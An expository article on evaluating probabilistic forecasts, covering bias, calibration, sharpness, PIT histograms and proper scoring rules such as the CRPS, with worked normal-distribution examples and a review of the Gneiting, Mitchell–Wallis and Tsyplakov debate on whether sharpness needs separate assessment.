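# Sharpness and Bias in the Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts

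## Bias, calibration and sharpness of a probabilistic forecast

A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for all the values an uncertain quantity might take, whereas a point forecast gives only one value. Meteorologists issue such probabilistic forecasts for temperature and wind speed, epidemiologists for the course of outbreaks, and central banks for inflation. The full set of probabilities is called the predictive distribution. A forecaster can express it as a density curve, a cumulative distribution function F (where F(x) is the probability of a value at or below x), or an ensemble. In weather forecasting, an ensemble is a set of values from many runs of one model, each with slightly different starting conditions.

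A distribution is harder to evaluate than a point forecast because the outcome is only a single number. Scoring rules address this by turning each forecast and its outcome into one penalty, which is averaged to rank forecasters. But forecasts with quite different faults can have the same average penalty, so a forecaster who wants to improve needs other measurements, chiefly of bias, calibration and sharpness.

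### Prediction intervals and coverage

An artificial example separates these properties. Suppose that the outcomes come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that nothing more can be known about any of them in advance. The ideal forecast is then always N(0, 1). The "wide" forecast, N(0, 2²), has the right mean but twice the right standard deviation. The "shifted" forecast, N(0.57, 1), has the right standard deviation but a mean that is 0.57 too high.

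A central 90% prediction interval leaves out 5% of the forecast probability at each end. For a normal distribution, it extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the mean. The ideal forecast's interval therefore runs from −1.645 to 1.645 and is 3.29 wide. The wide forecast's interval is 6.58 wide. The shifted forecast's interval is also 3.29 wide, but it runs from −1.07 to 2.21.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval, and for a 90% interval it should be close to 90%. The wide forecast covers 99.9% of the outcomes. The shifted forecast covers about 85%, with 14% of the outcomes below the interval and only about 1% above it. An evaluator who counts misses without noting the side would see mild overconfidence and might widen the interval instead of correcting its centre.

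Estimates of coverage and bias are imprecise in small samples. With 100 independent forecasts, the coverage of a correct 90% interval has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a result of 85% is weak evidence of a fault. Over the same 100 cases, the average error of the shifted forecast has a standard error of 0.1 and its true bias is 0.57, so in this example it takes far fewer forecasts to detect the bias than the fault in coverage.

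### PIT values and their histograms

Coverage checks a distribution only at the two ends of an interval, while the probability integral transform (PIT) checks the whole distribution. The PIT value of a case is F(y), the forecast probability of a value at or below the outcome y. An outcome of 1 has a PIT value of 0.84 under the ideal forecast, 0.69 under the wide forecast and 0.67 under the shifted forecast.

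If the forecasts are ideal, one outcome in ten falls below the forecast's 10% point, two in ten below its 20% point, and so on. PIT values from many cases are then uniform between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat. The histogram also shows coverage. With 20 bins, the 18 central ones contain the cases whose outcomes fell inside the central 90% intervals.

When a PIT histogram is not flat, its shape depends on how the forecast is wrong. Under the wide forecast, too many outcomes fall near the middle of the predictive distribution, so the histogram has a hump. Its two central tenths hold 39% of the PIT values instead of 20%, and each outer tenth holds about 0.5% instead of 10%. A narrow forecast, such as N(0, 0.5²), produces a U-shaped histogram, with 26% of the values in each outer tenth. The histogram of the shifted forecast slopes downward, with 24% of the values in the lowest tenth and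 3% in the highest, because the predictive distribution is too high and outcomes tend to fall in its lower part. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) drew these shapes in *Verification*, a guide to testing weather ensembles, using 100,000 simulated N(0, 1) outcomes and forecasts of N(0, 2²), N(0, 0.75²) and N(0.5, 1).

For ensembles, meteorologists instead plot a rank histogram, which counts how often the outcome takes each rank among the sorted ensemble values. Its shapes mean the same as those of a PIT histogram, though they do not identify a fault with certainty. Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) against taking every U as a sign of too little spread. The mistake can arise in a variant of the example where a forecaster issues N(0.57, 1) on a random half of the days and N(−0.57, 1) on the other half. The average bias is zero and the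 width is right every day, yet each outer tenth of the histogram holds about 13.5% of the PIT values, which produces a shallow U. Sorting the cases by the forecast issued would expose the two opposite biases.

Bias can also look like an error in width in another common check, which compares the average variance of an ensemble with the mean squared error of its mean. The two should agree apart from a small correction for the number of members. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, point out that a mean bias increases the squared error, so the ensemble appears to have too little spread. For the shifted forecast, the variance is 1 and the squared error averages 1 + 0.57², or 1.32. Tuning the spread until the two figures agreed would widen a distribution whose width was already correct. Dirkson and Buehner note that weather centres often rely on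 this comparison alone when they tune and monitor their ensembles.

### What each property requires

Bias is the systematic tendency of forecasts to lie above or below the outcomes. The simplest measure is the average of the forecast mean minus the outcome, which is zero for the wide forecast and +0.57 for the shifted one. It has the same units as the outcome, and its sign shows whether the forecasts should be lowered (positive) or raised (negative).

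Calibration is broader than bias. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), the source of much of the current vocabulary, defines it as the statistical consistency between the predictive distributions and the observations. A displaced centre or a wrong width breaks that consistency, so an unbiased forecast that is too wide is still miscalibrated.

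Sharpness is the concentration of the predictive distribution, and Gneiting and colleagues treat it as a property of the forecasts alone. They measure it by the width of the central 50% and 90% intervals. By this measure, the shifted forecast is as sharp as the ideal one. The narrow forecast is the sharpest, but its 90% interval, which is 1.64 wide, covers only 59% of the outcomes.

An evaluator can measure sharpness as soon as the forecaster issues the forecast, because the width of an interval depends only on F. Bias, coverage and PIT values also depend on y, and an evaluator needs many outcomes to assess them, because a single value is compatible with almost any distribution that gives it some probability. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can make a forecast sharper by quoting a smaller standard deviation, so sharpness should count in a forecast's favor only when there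 is also evidence of calibration.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule S(F, y) assigns a penalty to the forecast F when the outcome is y. It is proper if a forecaster who believes that the outcomes follow a distribution G can expect the lowest penalty by reporting G:

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every F, when Y follows G.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every report other than the forecaster's true belief has a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, but most later literature treats them as penalties, so lower scores are better.

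Propriety rules out some scores that look natural. Gneiting and Raftery discuss one that adds the squared error of the forecast mean to the forecast variance, which seems to penalize inaccuracy and vagueness fairly. When the outcomes follow N(0, 1), a forecast N(0, σ²) has an expected penalty of 1 + σ². This is lowest at σ = 0, so a forecaster who knows the true distribution does best by reporting a single value with no uncertainty. Mean bias is not a proper score either, because the wide forecast has the same bias as the ideal one, and neither is width alone, because it would rank the narrow forecast first.

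The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast density and y is the outcome. It depends only on the density at the outcome and rises steeply when that density is very small. If the outcome is 3, the logarithmic score is 5.4 for the ideal forecast N(0, 1) and 18.2 for the narrow forecast N(0, 0.5²), so a few such outcomes can dominate the average score.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is gentler with outliers. According to Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, it is the most commonly used score for forecasts of real-valued outcomes. Its definition is

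CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when x has reached the outcome and 0 before. The integral measures the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and the step that a perfect forecast would have drawn. An equivalent form is

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The expression starts from the average distance between the forecast and the outcome and then subtracts half the average distance between two draws. That subtraction gives an honestly uncertain forecaster some allowance for spread.

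Suppose a forecast gives probability ½ to a temperature of 2 degrees and ½ to 6 degrees, and the outcome is 3 degrees. The distances to the outcome are 1 and 3 degrees, so E|X − y| is 2. Two independent draws from the forecast differ by 4 degrees half of the time and agree otherwise, so E|X − X′| is also 2, and the CRPS is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1 degree. The integral gives the same answer. Between 2 and 3 degrees, F is ½ and the step is 0, which contributes 0.25. Between 3 and 6 degrees, F is ½ and the step is 1, which contributes 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. A point forecast of 6 degrees has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error, 3 degrees.

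For an outcome of 3, the CRPS is 2.7 for the narrow forecast and 2.4 for the ideal forecast, a much smaller gap than under the logarithmic score.

### Two faults, one score

The second form of the CRPS makes it easy to compute expected scores for the running example. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance v has average absolute value √(2v/π). For the ideal forecast, X − Y and X − X′ both have variance 2 and average absolute value 1.128, so the expected CRPS is 1.128 − 1.128/2 = 0.564. For the wide forecast, X − Y has variance 4 + 1 = 5 and average absolute value 1.784, while X − X′ has variance 8 and average absolute value 2.257, so the expected CRPS is 1.784 − 2.257/2 = 0.656. For the shifted forecast, X − Y has average absolute value 1.219 and X − X′ has the same distribution as in the ideal case, so the expected CRPS is 1.219 − 0.564 = 0.655.

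| Forecast | Bias | Width of 90% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, N(0, 1) | 0 | 3.29 | 90% | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| Wide, N(0, 2²) | 0 | 6.58 | 99.9% | 0.66 | 1.74 |
| Shifted, N(0.57, 1) | +0.57 | 3.29 | 85% | 0.65–0.66 | 1.58 |
| Narrow, N(0, 0.5²) | 0 | 1.64 | 59% | 0.61 | 2.23 |

The wide and shifted forecasts have almost the same CRPS, about a sixth worse than the ideal forecast's, but they need different corrections. The wide forecast becomes ideal if its standard deviation is halved, and the shifted forecast becomes ideal if its centre is lowered by 0.57. Swapping these corrections makes both forecasts worse, raising the CRPS to 0.71 for the wide forecast and 0.72 for the shifted one. Choosing the right correction requires the bias and width columns, because the score alone doesn't distinguish a shifted forecast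 from one that is too wide.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen write that scores may hide "the direction of bias". In the example, a forecast centred at −0.57 has the same expected CRPS as one centred at +0.57. They therefore recommend looking at mean bias to understand a single model, but never to rank competing models.

The shifted and wide forecasts tie under the CRPS, but the logarithmic score clearly favours the shifted one. The centre would have to be off by about 0.80 for the two to tie under the logarithmic score. The two scores also treat errors in width differently. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that the expected CRPS is always higher for a forecast that is too wide by some factor than for one that is too narrow by the same factor. For normal distributions, the logarithmic score penalises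 the narrow forecast more. In the table, the narrow forecast has a better CRPS than the wide one (0.61 against 0.66) but a much worse logarithmic score. Buchweitz and colleagues also found traces of the effect in rankings from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams. Forecasters with relatively diffuse distributions generally ranked at least as high under the logarithmic score as under the CRPS, while those with relatively sharp distributions generally ranked at least as high under the CRPS.

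Under a proper score, the true distribution has the lowest expected penalty, but propriety does not determine the ranking of imperfect forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

When the errors are roughly normal, it is possible to work backwards from a change in the CRPS to its causes. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, derived a formula for the expected score. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error of the ensemble mean, and let b and s be the bias and the ensemble's standard deviation, each divided by ε. Then

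expected CRPS = (ε/√π) × [√(2 + 2s²) · exp(−b²/(2 + 2s²)) + √π · b · erf(b/√(2 + 2s²)) − s],

where erf is the error function. With ε = 1, the values s = 2 and b = 0 give the score of the wide forecast, and s = 1 and b = 0.57 that of the shifted one.

In *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, Leutbecher and Haiden applied the formula to a new version of the model used by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The new version was better than the old one overall, but in the tropics its CRPS for temperature at the 250 hPa pressure level, high in the troposphere, was several percent worse. They attributed 86% of the deterioration to a change in bias of less than 0.1 degrees, 14% to larger random errors of the ensemble mean and less than 0.1% to a change in spread.

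Leutbecher and Haiden also warn developers against tuning the width of a biased model to the CRPS alone. For a forecast centred at 0.57, the standard deviation with the lowest expected CRPS is about 1.16 rather than 1, because the extra width partly compensates for the bias. This improves the CRPS only slightly, from 0.655 to 0.651, and leaves the distribution too wide if developers later remove the bias. Leutbecher and Haiden therefore recommend scoring bias-corrected forecasts as well when the aim is to get the spread right.

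### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues proposed that a forecaster should maximise the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration. Under this rule, width is used to compare only forecasts that are calibrated. The narrow, wide and shifted forecasts all fail this condition, so the rule does not rank them, and the narrow forecast's short intervals do not count in its favour. Each forecast needs its own correction before their widths can be meaningfully compared.

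The rule matters most when several forecasters pass the calibration checks but use different amounts of information. A climatological forecast issues the long-run distribution of outcomes every time. It can have a flat PIT histogram and correct coverage without using any information about the particular day. Its greater width distinguishes it from a better-informed forecast.

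## Four simulated forecasters that calibration checks cannot tell apart

Gneiting and colleagues opened their 2007 paper with a simulation of four forecasters. One issues the true distribution, one issues the climatological forecast, and two have systematic faults, yet all four produce PIT histograms that look flat.

In each round, a computer draws a number μ from N(0, 1) and then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1). In weather terms, μ stands for everything a forecaster could know about the current state of the atmosphere, and the remaining standard deviation of 1 is uncertainty that nobody can remove. There are 10,000 rounds, and in each one every forecaster issues a distribution before the outcome appears:

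- The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1).
- The climatological forecaster issues N(0, 2) every time. The 2 is a variance, so the standard deviation is √2, or 1.41.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist Tom Hamill, also knows μ but hands the task at random to one of three students. One student issues N(μ + 0.5, 1), another N(μ − 0.5, 1) and another N(μ, 1.3²).

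| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 50% interval | Average width of 90% interval | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 1.52 | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 1.49 | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |

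The coverage columns barely help an evaluator tell the four forecasters apart. With 10,000 cases, the coverage of a correct 90% interval has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The climatological forecaster's observed coverage is the furthest from 90%, even though its true coverage is exactly 90%. Only Hamill's forecaster has the wrong true coverage, at 89.4%. Mean bias doesn't help either, because it is zero in the long run for all four.

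Gneiting and colleagues call these forecasters caricatures, but add that in practice evaluators often encounter climatological reference forecasts and conditional biases (biases that change from case to case).

### Why the climatological forecaster passes

The outcome is μ plus an independent error, both drawn from N(0, 1). The variances of independent quantities add, so over many rounds the outcomes follow N(0, 2), which is the distribution the climatological forecaster issues. The forecast mean and the average outcome are both 0, so this forecaster has no bias.

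The PIT values are uniform for the same reason. The forecast's 10% point is always −1.81, and one in ten outcomes falls below it because the outcomes follow N(0, 2). The same holds for every other probability. The argument never uses the value of μ in a particular round.

The climatological forecaster ignores μ, so its 90% interval always runs from −2.33 to 2.33. When the rounds are grouped by μ, this interval covers 98% of the outcomes where μ is 0 but only 63% where μ is 2. Averaged over all values of μ, its coverage is 90%.

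An evaluator who has only the climatological forecasts and the outcomes cannot form such groups. Sorting cases by the forecast issued exposes many hidden biases, but here it leaves a single group because the forecast never changes. The climatological forecaster therefore meets even the strict standard of auto-calibration (Gneiting and Resin, 2021, *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*). This standard requires that, among the cases in which the forecaster issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution.

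In one sense, the climatological forecaster makes no error. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call a forecast ideal relative to a body of information if it equals the distribution of the outcome given that information. N(μ, 1) is ideal for someone who knows μ, and N(0, 2) is ideal for someone who knows nothing about the particular round. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) concludes from this that two such forecasters differ in sharpness only because their forecasts are based on different information.

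A calibration check can separate them if it uses that extra information. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, require a forecaster's PIT values to be uniform whatever the competing forecasters predict. The climatological forecaster fails this test against the ideal one, because half of its PIT values are above 0.86 in rounds where the ideal forecast is centred at 1.5. The limitation therefore applies to checks that assess each forecaster separately, which is how evaluators normally use PIT histograms and coverage.

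### How opposite errors cancel

The unfocused forecaster's distribution has its mean at μ + 0.5 when τ is +1 and μ − 0.5 when τ is −1. It is also slightly too wide, with a standard deviation of 1.12. When τ is +1, the forecast's 10% point lies 0.94 below μ, and 17.4% of outcomes fall below it. When τ is −1, the 10% point lies 1.94 below μ, and 2.6% of outcomes fall below it, which brings the average to 10%.

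This cancellation is exact at every probability. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1), and suppose that the forecast's p point lies at μ + x when τ is +1. By the definition of the mixture,

p = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)].

When τ is −1, the forecast is the same mixture moved down by 1, so its p point is at μ + x − 1. Outcomes fall below the p point with probability Φ(x) when τ is 1 and Φ(x − 1) when τ is −1. The two cases are equally common, so the overall probability is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)], which equals p.

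For Hamill's forecaster, the cancellation is only approximate. The student who is 0.5 too high puts 21.7% of the PIT values in the lowest tenth and 3.7% in the highest, and the student who is 0.5 too low does the reverse. Together they produce a shallow U, with 12.7% in each outer tenth. The student whose distribution is too wide produces a hump, with 4.8% in each outer tenth. Pooling all three puts 10.1% in each outer tenth, close to the 10% expected under uniformity. Gneiting and colleagues show that the cumulative share of PIT values differs from uniformity by at most 0.32 percentage points. In a 20-bin histogram of 10,000 rounds, the lowest bin should hold about 528 values instead of 500, and that count typically varies by about 22 by chance.

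Hamill built the example because meteorologists commonly took a flat rank histogram as a sign of a reliable ensemble. His paper *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* showed that unreliable ensembles can produce one too. Flatness is necessary for an ideal forecast, but his counterexample proved that it is not sufficient. *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, by Marzban, Wang and colleagues, describes the original set-up, in which the observations came from a standard normal distribution and the forecasts from a mixture of normal distributions with different means and standard deviations. Gneiting and colleagues added the changing μ, which let them include a climatological forecaster alongside Hamill's.

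### Probabilistic and marginal calibration

Gneiting and colleagues call a forecaster probabilistically calibrated if its PIT values are uniformly distributed. The ideal, climatological and unfocused forecasters meet this condition exactly, and Hamill's forecaster very nearly meets it.

Marginal calibration is a different requirement. It holds if the average of all the predictive distributions equals the long-run distribution of the outcomes:

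E[F(y)] = P(Y ≤ y) for every y.

In weather terms, the climate that the forecasts imply should match the actual climate. To check this, an evaluator averages the forecast cumulative curves, subtracts the cumulative curve of the observed outcomes and plots the difference, which should stay close to zero.

The unfocused forecaster fails this check. Since μ is distributed as N(0, 1), the average forecast is a mixture of N(0, 2), with weight ½, and N(−1, 2) and N(1, 2), with weight ¼ each. Its variance is 2.5, whereas the outcomes have a variance of 2. On average, the forecaster gives outcomes above 3 a probability of 2.9%, but only 1.7% of outcomes are that high. A user who acts on warnings of high values would prepare for them too often, even though the PIT values are uniform.

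Hamill's forecaster fails in the same way. In *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables*, Gneiting (2004) drew one random value from each forecast in an early version of the simulation and compared these values with the outcomes. The 5th and 95th percentiles were −2.37 and 2.31 for the outcomes, −2.34 and 2.37 for the climatological forecaster, and −2.59 and 2.64 for Hamill's forecaster.

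Sorting by the forecast issued would also expose the unfocused forecaster. Suppose the forecast is an equal mixture of N(1.5, 1) and N(2.5, 1), which has mean 2. It could come from μ = 1.5 with τ = +1 or from μ = 2.5 with τ = −1. Values of μ near 1.5 are about seven times as common as values near 2.5, so the outcomes that follow this forecast average only 1.6. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), which examines calibration beyond high thresholds, likewise finds a fault in the unfocused forecaster, but it finds one in the climatological forecaster only when the check takes account of μ.

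Marginal calibration plots therefore identify two of the three imperfect forecasters. The third, the climatological forecaster, passes both checks. A forecaster that passes both may still have used its information poorly, and its probabilities may not even be reliable. Gneiting and Resin constructed a forecaster for an outcome with three possible values, low, middle and high. In a third of the cases, the forecaster gives the middle value a probability of 50% when its true probability is 80%. Errors in the remaining cases offset this one exactly, so the forecaster is both probabilistically and marginally calibrated.

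### What width and scores add

The average width of the 90% interval differs among all four forecasters. It is 3.29 for the ideal forecaster, 3.62 for Hamill's, 3.68 for the unfocused and 4.65 for the climatological. The order is the same for the average width of the 50% interval.

Both proper scores also rank the forecasters correctly, without any need to measure interval widths. The CRPS rises from 0.56 for the ideal forecaster to 0.61, 0.63 and 0.78 for the others, and the logarithmic score rises from 1.41 to 1.52, 1.53 and 1.75. The simulation therefore shows that calibration checks need to be supplemented with another measure, which could be interval width or a proper score. It gives no evidence that a proper score needs to be supplemented with width, and whether sharpness should be a separate criterion is disputed.

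Gneiting and colleagues criticized comparisons of spatial, macroeconomic and financial models that had relied on uniform PIT values and the accuracy of point forecasts. They asked for routine assessments of sharpness through interval widths and proper scores. Their simulation is a stronger argument against using the PIT alone than against using the PIT combined with point accuracy. The mean squared error of the forecast mean is 1 for the ideal forecaster, 1.17 for Hamill's, 1.25 for the unfocused and 2 for the climatological, so point accuracy would also have produced the same ranking here.

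For the ideal and climatological forecasters, width and expected score agree because both are proportional to the forecast's standard deviation, σ. A normal forecast that is ideal for its information has an expected CRPS of σ/√π and a 90% interval 3.29σ wide. Both figures are √2 times as large for the climatological forecaster as for the ideal one.

No such rule holds for Hamill's forecaster. The two students with shifted forecasts have 90% intervals 3.29 wide, the same as the ideal forecaster's, and an expected CRPS of 0.63. The student with the correct centre has a wider interval, 4.28, but a better expected CRPS, 0.58. Hamill's intervals are wider on average than the ideal forecaster's only because of this student, but most of the loss in CRPS comes from the other two.

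### Equal widths with different errors

Gneiting and colleagues included two more forecasters among their theoretical examples. The mean-biased forecaster issues N(μ + τ, 1), with τ again +1 or −1 at random, so its mean is always 1 too high or 1 too low. The sign-biased forecaster, called sign-reversed in later papers, issues N(−μ, 1), using the available information with the wrong sign. Both have the ideal forecaster's standard deviation of 1 in every round and an average bias of zero.

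The expected values below are calculated from the normal distributions involved. The climatological forecaster's expected scores differ slightly from its simulated scores because of sampling error.

| Forecaster | Width of 90% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | PIT values in each outer tenth | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, N(μ, 1) | 3.29 | 90% | 10% | 0.56 | 1.42 |
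| Mean-biased, N(μ ± 1, 1) | 3.29 | 74% | 20% | 0.84 | 1.92 |
| Sign-biased, N(−μ, 1) | 3.29 | 54% | 28% | 1.39 | 3.42 |
| Climatological, N(0, 2) | 4.65 | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.77 |

Width cannot distinguish the first three forecasters, although the sign-biased forecaster's expected CRPS is about two and a half times the ideal forecaster's. Ranking by width would also put the mean-biased and sign-biased forecasters ahead of the climatological one, but both scores rank them behind it. Their PIT histograms are clearly U-shaped, so the histogram detects the problem here when width does not.

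The marginal check detects the mean-biased forecaster, whose average forecast has a variance of 3 instead of 2, but not the sign-biased forecaster. Because −μ has the same distribution as μ, the sign-biased forecaster's average forecast is N(0, 2), which is also the distribution of the outcomes. This forecaster is marginally but not probabilistically calibrated, and the unfocused forecaster is the reverse, so neither kind of calibration implies the other.

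Changing the sign of the sign-biased forecaster's mean would make the forecast ideal at its original width. The U-shaped histogram, however, could easily lead an evaluator to widen the forecast instead. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to √5 would make the PIT values uniform and bring the coverage to 90%, but the 90% interval would then be 7.36 wide, much wider than that of the climatological forecaster, who knows nothing about μ.

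## The objection that no separate sharpness criterion is needed

Gneiting and colleagues used their simulation to argue for routine assessments of sharpness. The economists James Mitchell and Kenneth Wallis replied in *Evaluating density forecasts* (2011) that the simulation has features that are unrealistic for time-series forecasting. They argued that existing statistical methods distinguish good forecasts from bad ones in a more realistic example, so a "subsidiary criterion of sharpness" is unnecessary.

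The example is unrealistic mainly because the computer draws a new μ in every round, independently of the past, so earlier outcomes do not help predict the next one. Inflation and economic growth, by contrast, persist from one quarter to the next. A forecaster who overlooks part of that persistence makes errors that are correlated over time. A PIT histogram cannot show this correlation because it ignores the order of the cases. Mitchell and Wallis therefore ask for PIT values that are both uniform and independent over time, a condition they call complete calibration.

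### Tests on an autoregressive series

In their example, each value depends on the two before it:

Yₜ = φ₁Yₜ₋₁ + φ₂Yₜ₋₂ + εₜ, where εₜ follows N(0, 1).

The ideal forecaster knows both earlier values and issues a normal distribution with variance 1. A "latest-value" forecaster uses only Yₜ₋₁, and a "delayed" forecaster, who receives the data one period late, uses only Yₜ₋₂. Each of these two issues the correct normal distribution given the one value it uses, so their PIT histograms are flat.

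Wallis (2011), in *Combining forecasts*, gives results for four pairs of coefficients, each with 500 simulated series of 150 observations. The Berkowitz test converts each PIT value p into Φ⁻¹(p). Under complete calibration, the converted values are independent draws from N(0, 1), and the test checks for a mean other than 0, a variance other than 1, or correlation between neighbouring values. The information test compares a forecaster's average logarithmic score with the ideal forecaster's. The expected gap is the Kullback–Leibler information criterion, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. The table shows how often each test rejected a forecaster at the 5% level.

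| φ₁, φ₂ | Latest-value: forecast variance | Berkowitz test | Information test | Delayed: forecast variance | Berkowitz test | Information test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, −0.6 | 1.56 | 100% | 98% | 4.52 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15, 0.2 | 1.04 | 17% | 25% | 1.02 | 30% | 15% |
| 0, 0.95 | 10.26 | 99% | 100% | 1 | 5.6% | – |
| −0.5, 0.3 | 1.10 | 62% | 46% | 1.27 | 97% | 93% |

With coefficients 1.5 and −0.6, neighbouring errors of the latest-value forecaster have a correlation of 0.56, and the Berkowitz test rejected this forecaster in every series despite its flat histogram. With coefficients 0 and 0.95, the delayed forecaster is the ideal one, so its 5.6% rejection rate is a false-alarm rate. The tests have little power with coefficients 0.15 and 0.2, where the series is close to pure noise. This matters little, because the latest-value forecaster's standard deviation and expected CRPS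 are then only 2% above the ideal forecaster's.

These results support the claim that a calibration check need not stop at a flat histogram. They are weaker evidence against a separate sharpness criterion, because the information test itself depends on sharpness. If a forecaster issues the correct normal distribution given its own information, its expected gap in logarithmic score from the ideal forecaster is ½ log(σ²/σ₀²), where σ² is the variance of its forecast and σ₀² is the variance of the ideal forecast. In the first row of the table, the gap is 0.22 for the latest-value forecaster and 0.75 for the delayed one. The test therefore measures the difference in sharpness, but through a proper score. Gneiting and colleagues had also recommended proper scores, so the two sides disagree only about whether to examine sharpness separately.

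### Information from outside the series

Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, a comment on a paper with the same main title, argued that neither side had defined calibration generally enough. Gneiting and colleagues had not stressed that calibration is conditional on information, and complete calibration was too narrow because it suits only one-step-ahead forecasts made from the series' own past.

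Even the ideal forecaster's PIT values are dependent when forecasts are made two steps ahead, because two consecutive forecasts both miss the shock in the period they share. Independence is also hard to interpret when the cases are places or people, as the framework of Gneiting and colleagues allows.

A more serious difficulty arises when useful information comes from outside the series, as μ does in the 2007 simulation. The rounds there are independent, so every forecaster's PIT values are independent too. The climatological forecaster is completely calibrated, and the Berkowitz test would not reject it more often than the false-alarm rate, however many rounds were run. Mitchell and Wallis can reply that such a series is unusual in economics, but economic forecasters often use information from other series too. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*,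 considers the term "complete calibration" misleading and prefers "autoregressive calibration".

Tsyplakov also constructed a series whose past values help predict the next one in a way that the usual tests miss. The rule converts the previous value into a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a large whole number, and uses the digits after the decimal point to set the mean of the next value. The values look like unrelated draws from N(0, 1), and a forecaster who always issues N(0, 1) passes the ordinary PIT tests. Someone who knows the rule can issue a normal distribution with a much smaller variance λ. If λ is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the expected CRPS is a tenth as large. Tsyplakov acknowledges that the example is artificial, but comparing average scores would quickly reveal the difference between the two forecasters.

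A test can detect missing information if it uses a competing forecast. Tsyplakov's version compares the actual score gap between two forecasters with the gap implied by one forecaster's own distributions. If the climatological forecaster's N(0, 2) were the right distribution given everything known in the 2007 simulation, the forecasts N(μ, 1) would have a logarithmic score 0.65 worse than N(0, 2) on average. They actually score 0.35 better, so the climatological forecaster fails. Like Strähl and Ziegel's cross-calibration, this test works only if someone has issued a better-informed forecast.

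Tsyplakov recommends choosing among forecasters by their average proper score and sees little need for hypothesis tests in that choice. The reason is that if a user takes the action that is best according to the forecast, the resulting loss is a proper score. Diagnostic tests are still useful for showing how to improve a model. Tsyplakov agrees with Mitchell and Wallis that a separate sharpness criterion is "somewhat excessive", but disagrees with their criticism of the conjecture behind it.

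### The sharpness principle

That conjecture is the sharpness principle. Gneiting and colleagues proposed, in deliberately loose terms, that finding the ideal forecast and maximising sharpness subject to calibration are the same goal. A weaker version holds that the forecasts of any sufficiently calibrated forecaster are at least as spread out as those of the ideal forecaster. Whether either version is true depends on the kind of calibration.

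Probabilistic calibration is enough when the forecaster always issues the same distribution F. Let G₁, …, G_T be the true distributions in T cases. Uniform PIT values then require F to equal the average of these distributions. The variance of such a mixture is the average variance of its components plus the variance of their means, so

var(F) ≥ (1/T) Σ var(Gₜ),

with equality only if all the true means are the same. The climatological forecaster's variance of 2, against the ideal forecaster's 1, is an example.

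The bound fails once the forecasts vary. Gneiting and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally common situations, in which the outcomes have distributions G₁ and G₂. Both distributions are symmetric about zero, with variances σ² and λ²σ². For a number a greater than 1, with λ less than 1/a, the forecaster issues

F₁(x) = ½[G₁(x) + G₂(x/a)] and F₂(x) = F₁(ax).

If x is the p-quantile of F₁, then x/a is the p-quantile of F₂. Outcomes fall below the forecast's p-quantile with probability G₁(x) in the first situation and G₂(x/a) in the second. These probabilities average to F₁(x) = p, so the PIT values are uniform.

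With σ = 1, a = 2 and λ = 0.25, the true variances are 1 and 0.0625, totaling 1.06, and the forecast variances are 0.625 and 0.156, totaling 0.78. The forecaster is therefore probabilistically calibrated and sharper than the ideal forecaster, but only because it is overconfident when outcomes are more variable and underconfident when they are less variable. If G₁ and G₂ are normal, its 90% intervals cover 81% of the outcomes in the first situation and 99% in the second. The ideal forecaster still has the better expected CRPS, 0.353 compared with 0.361.

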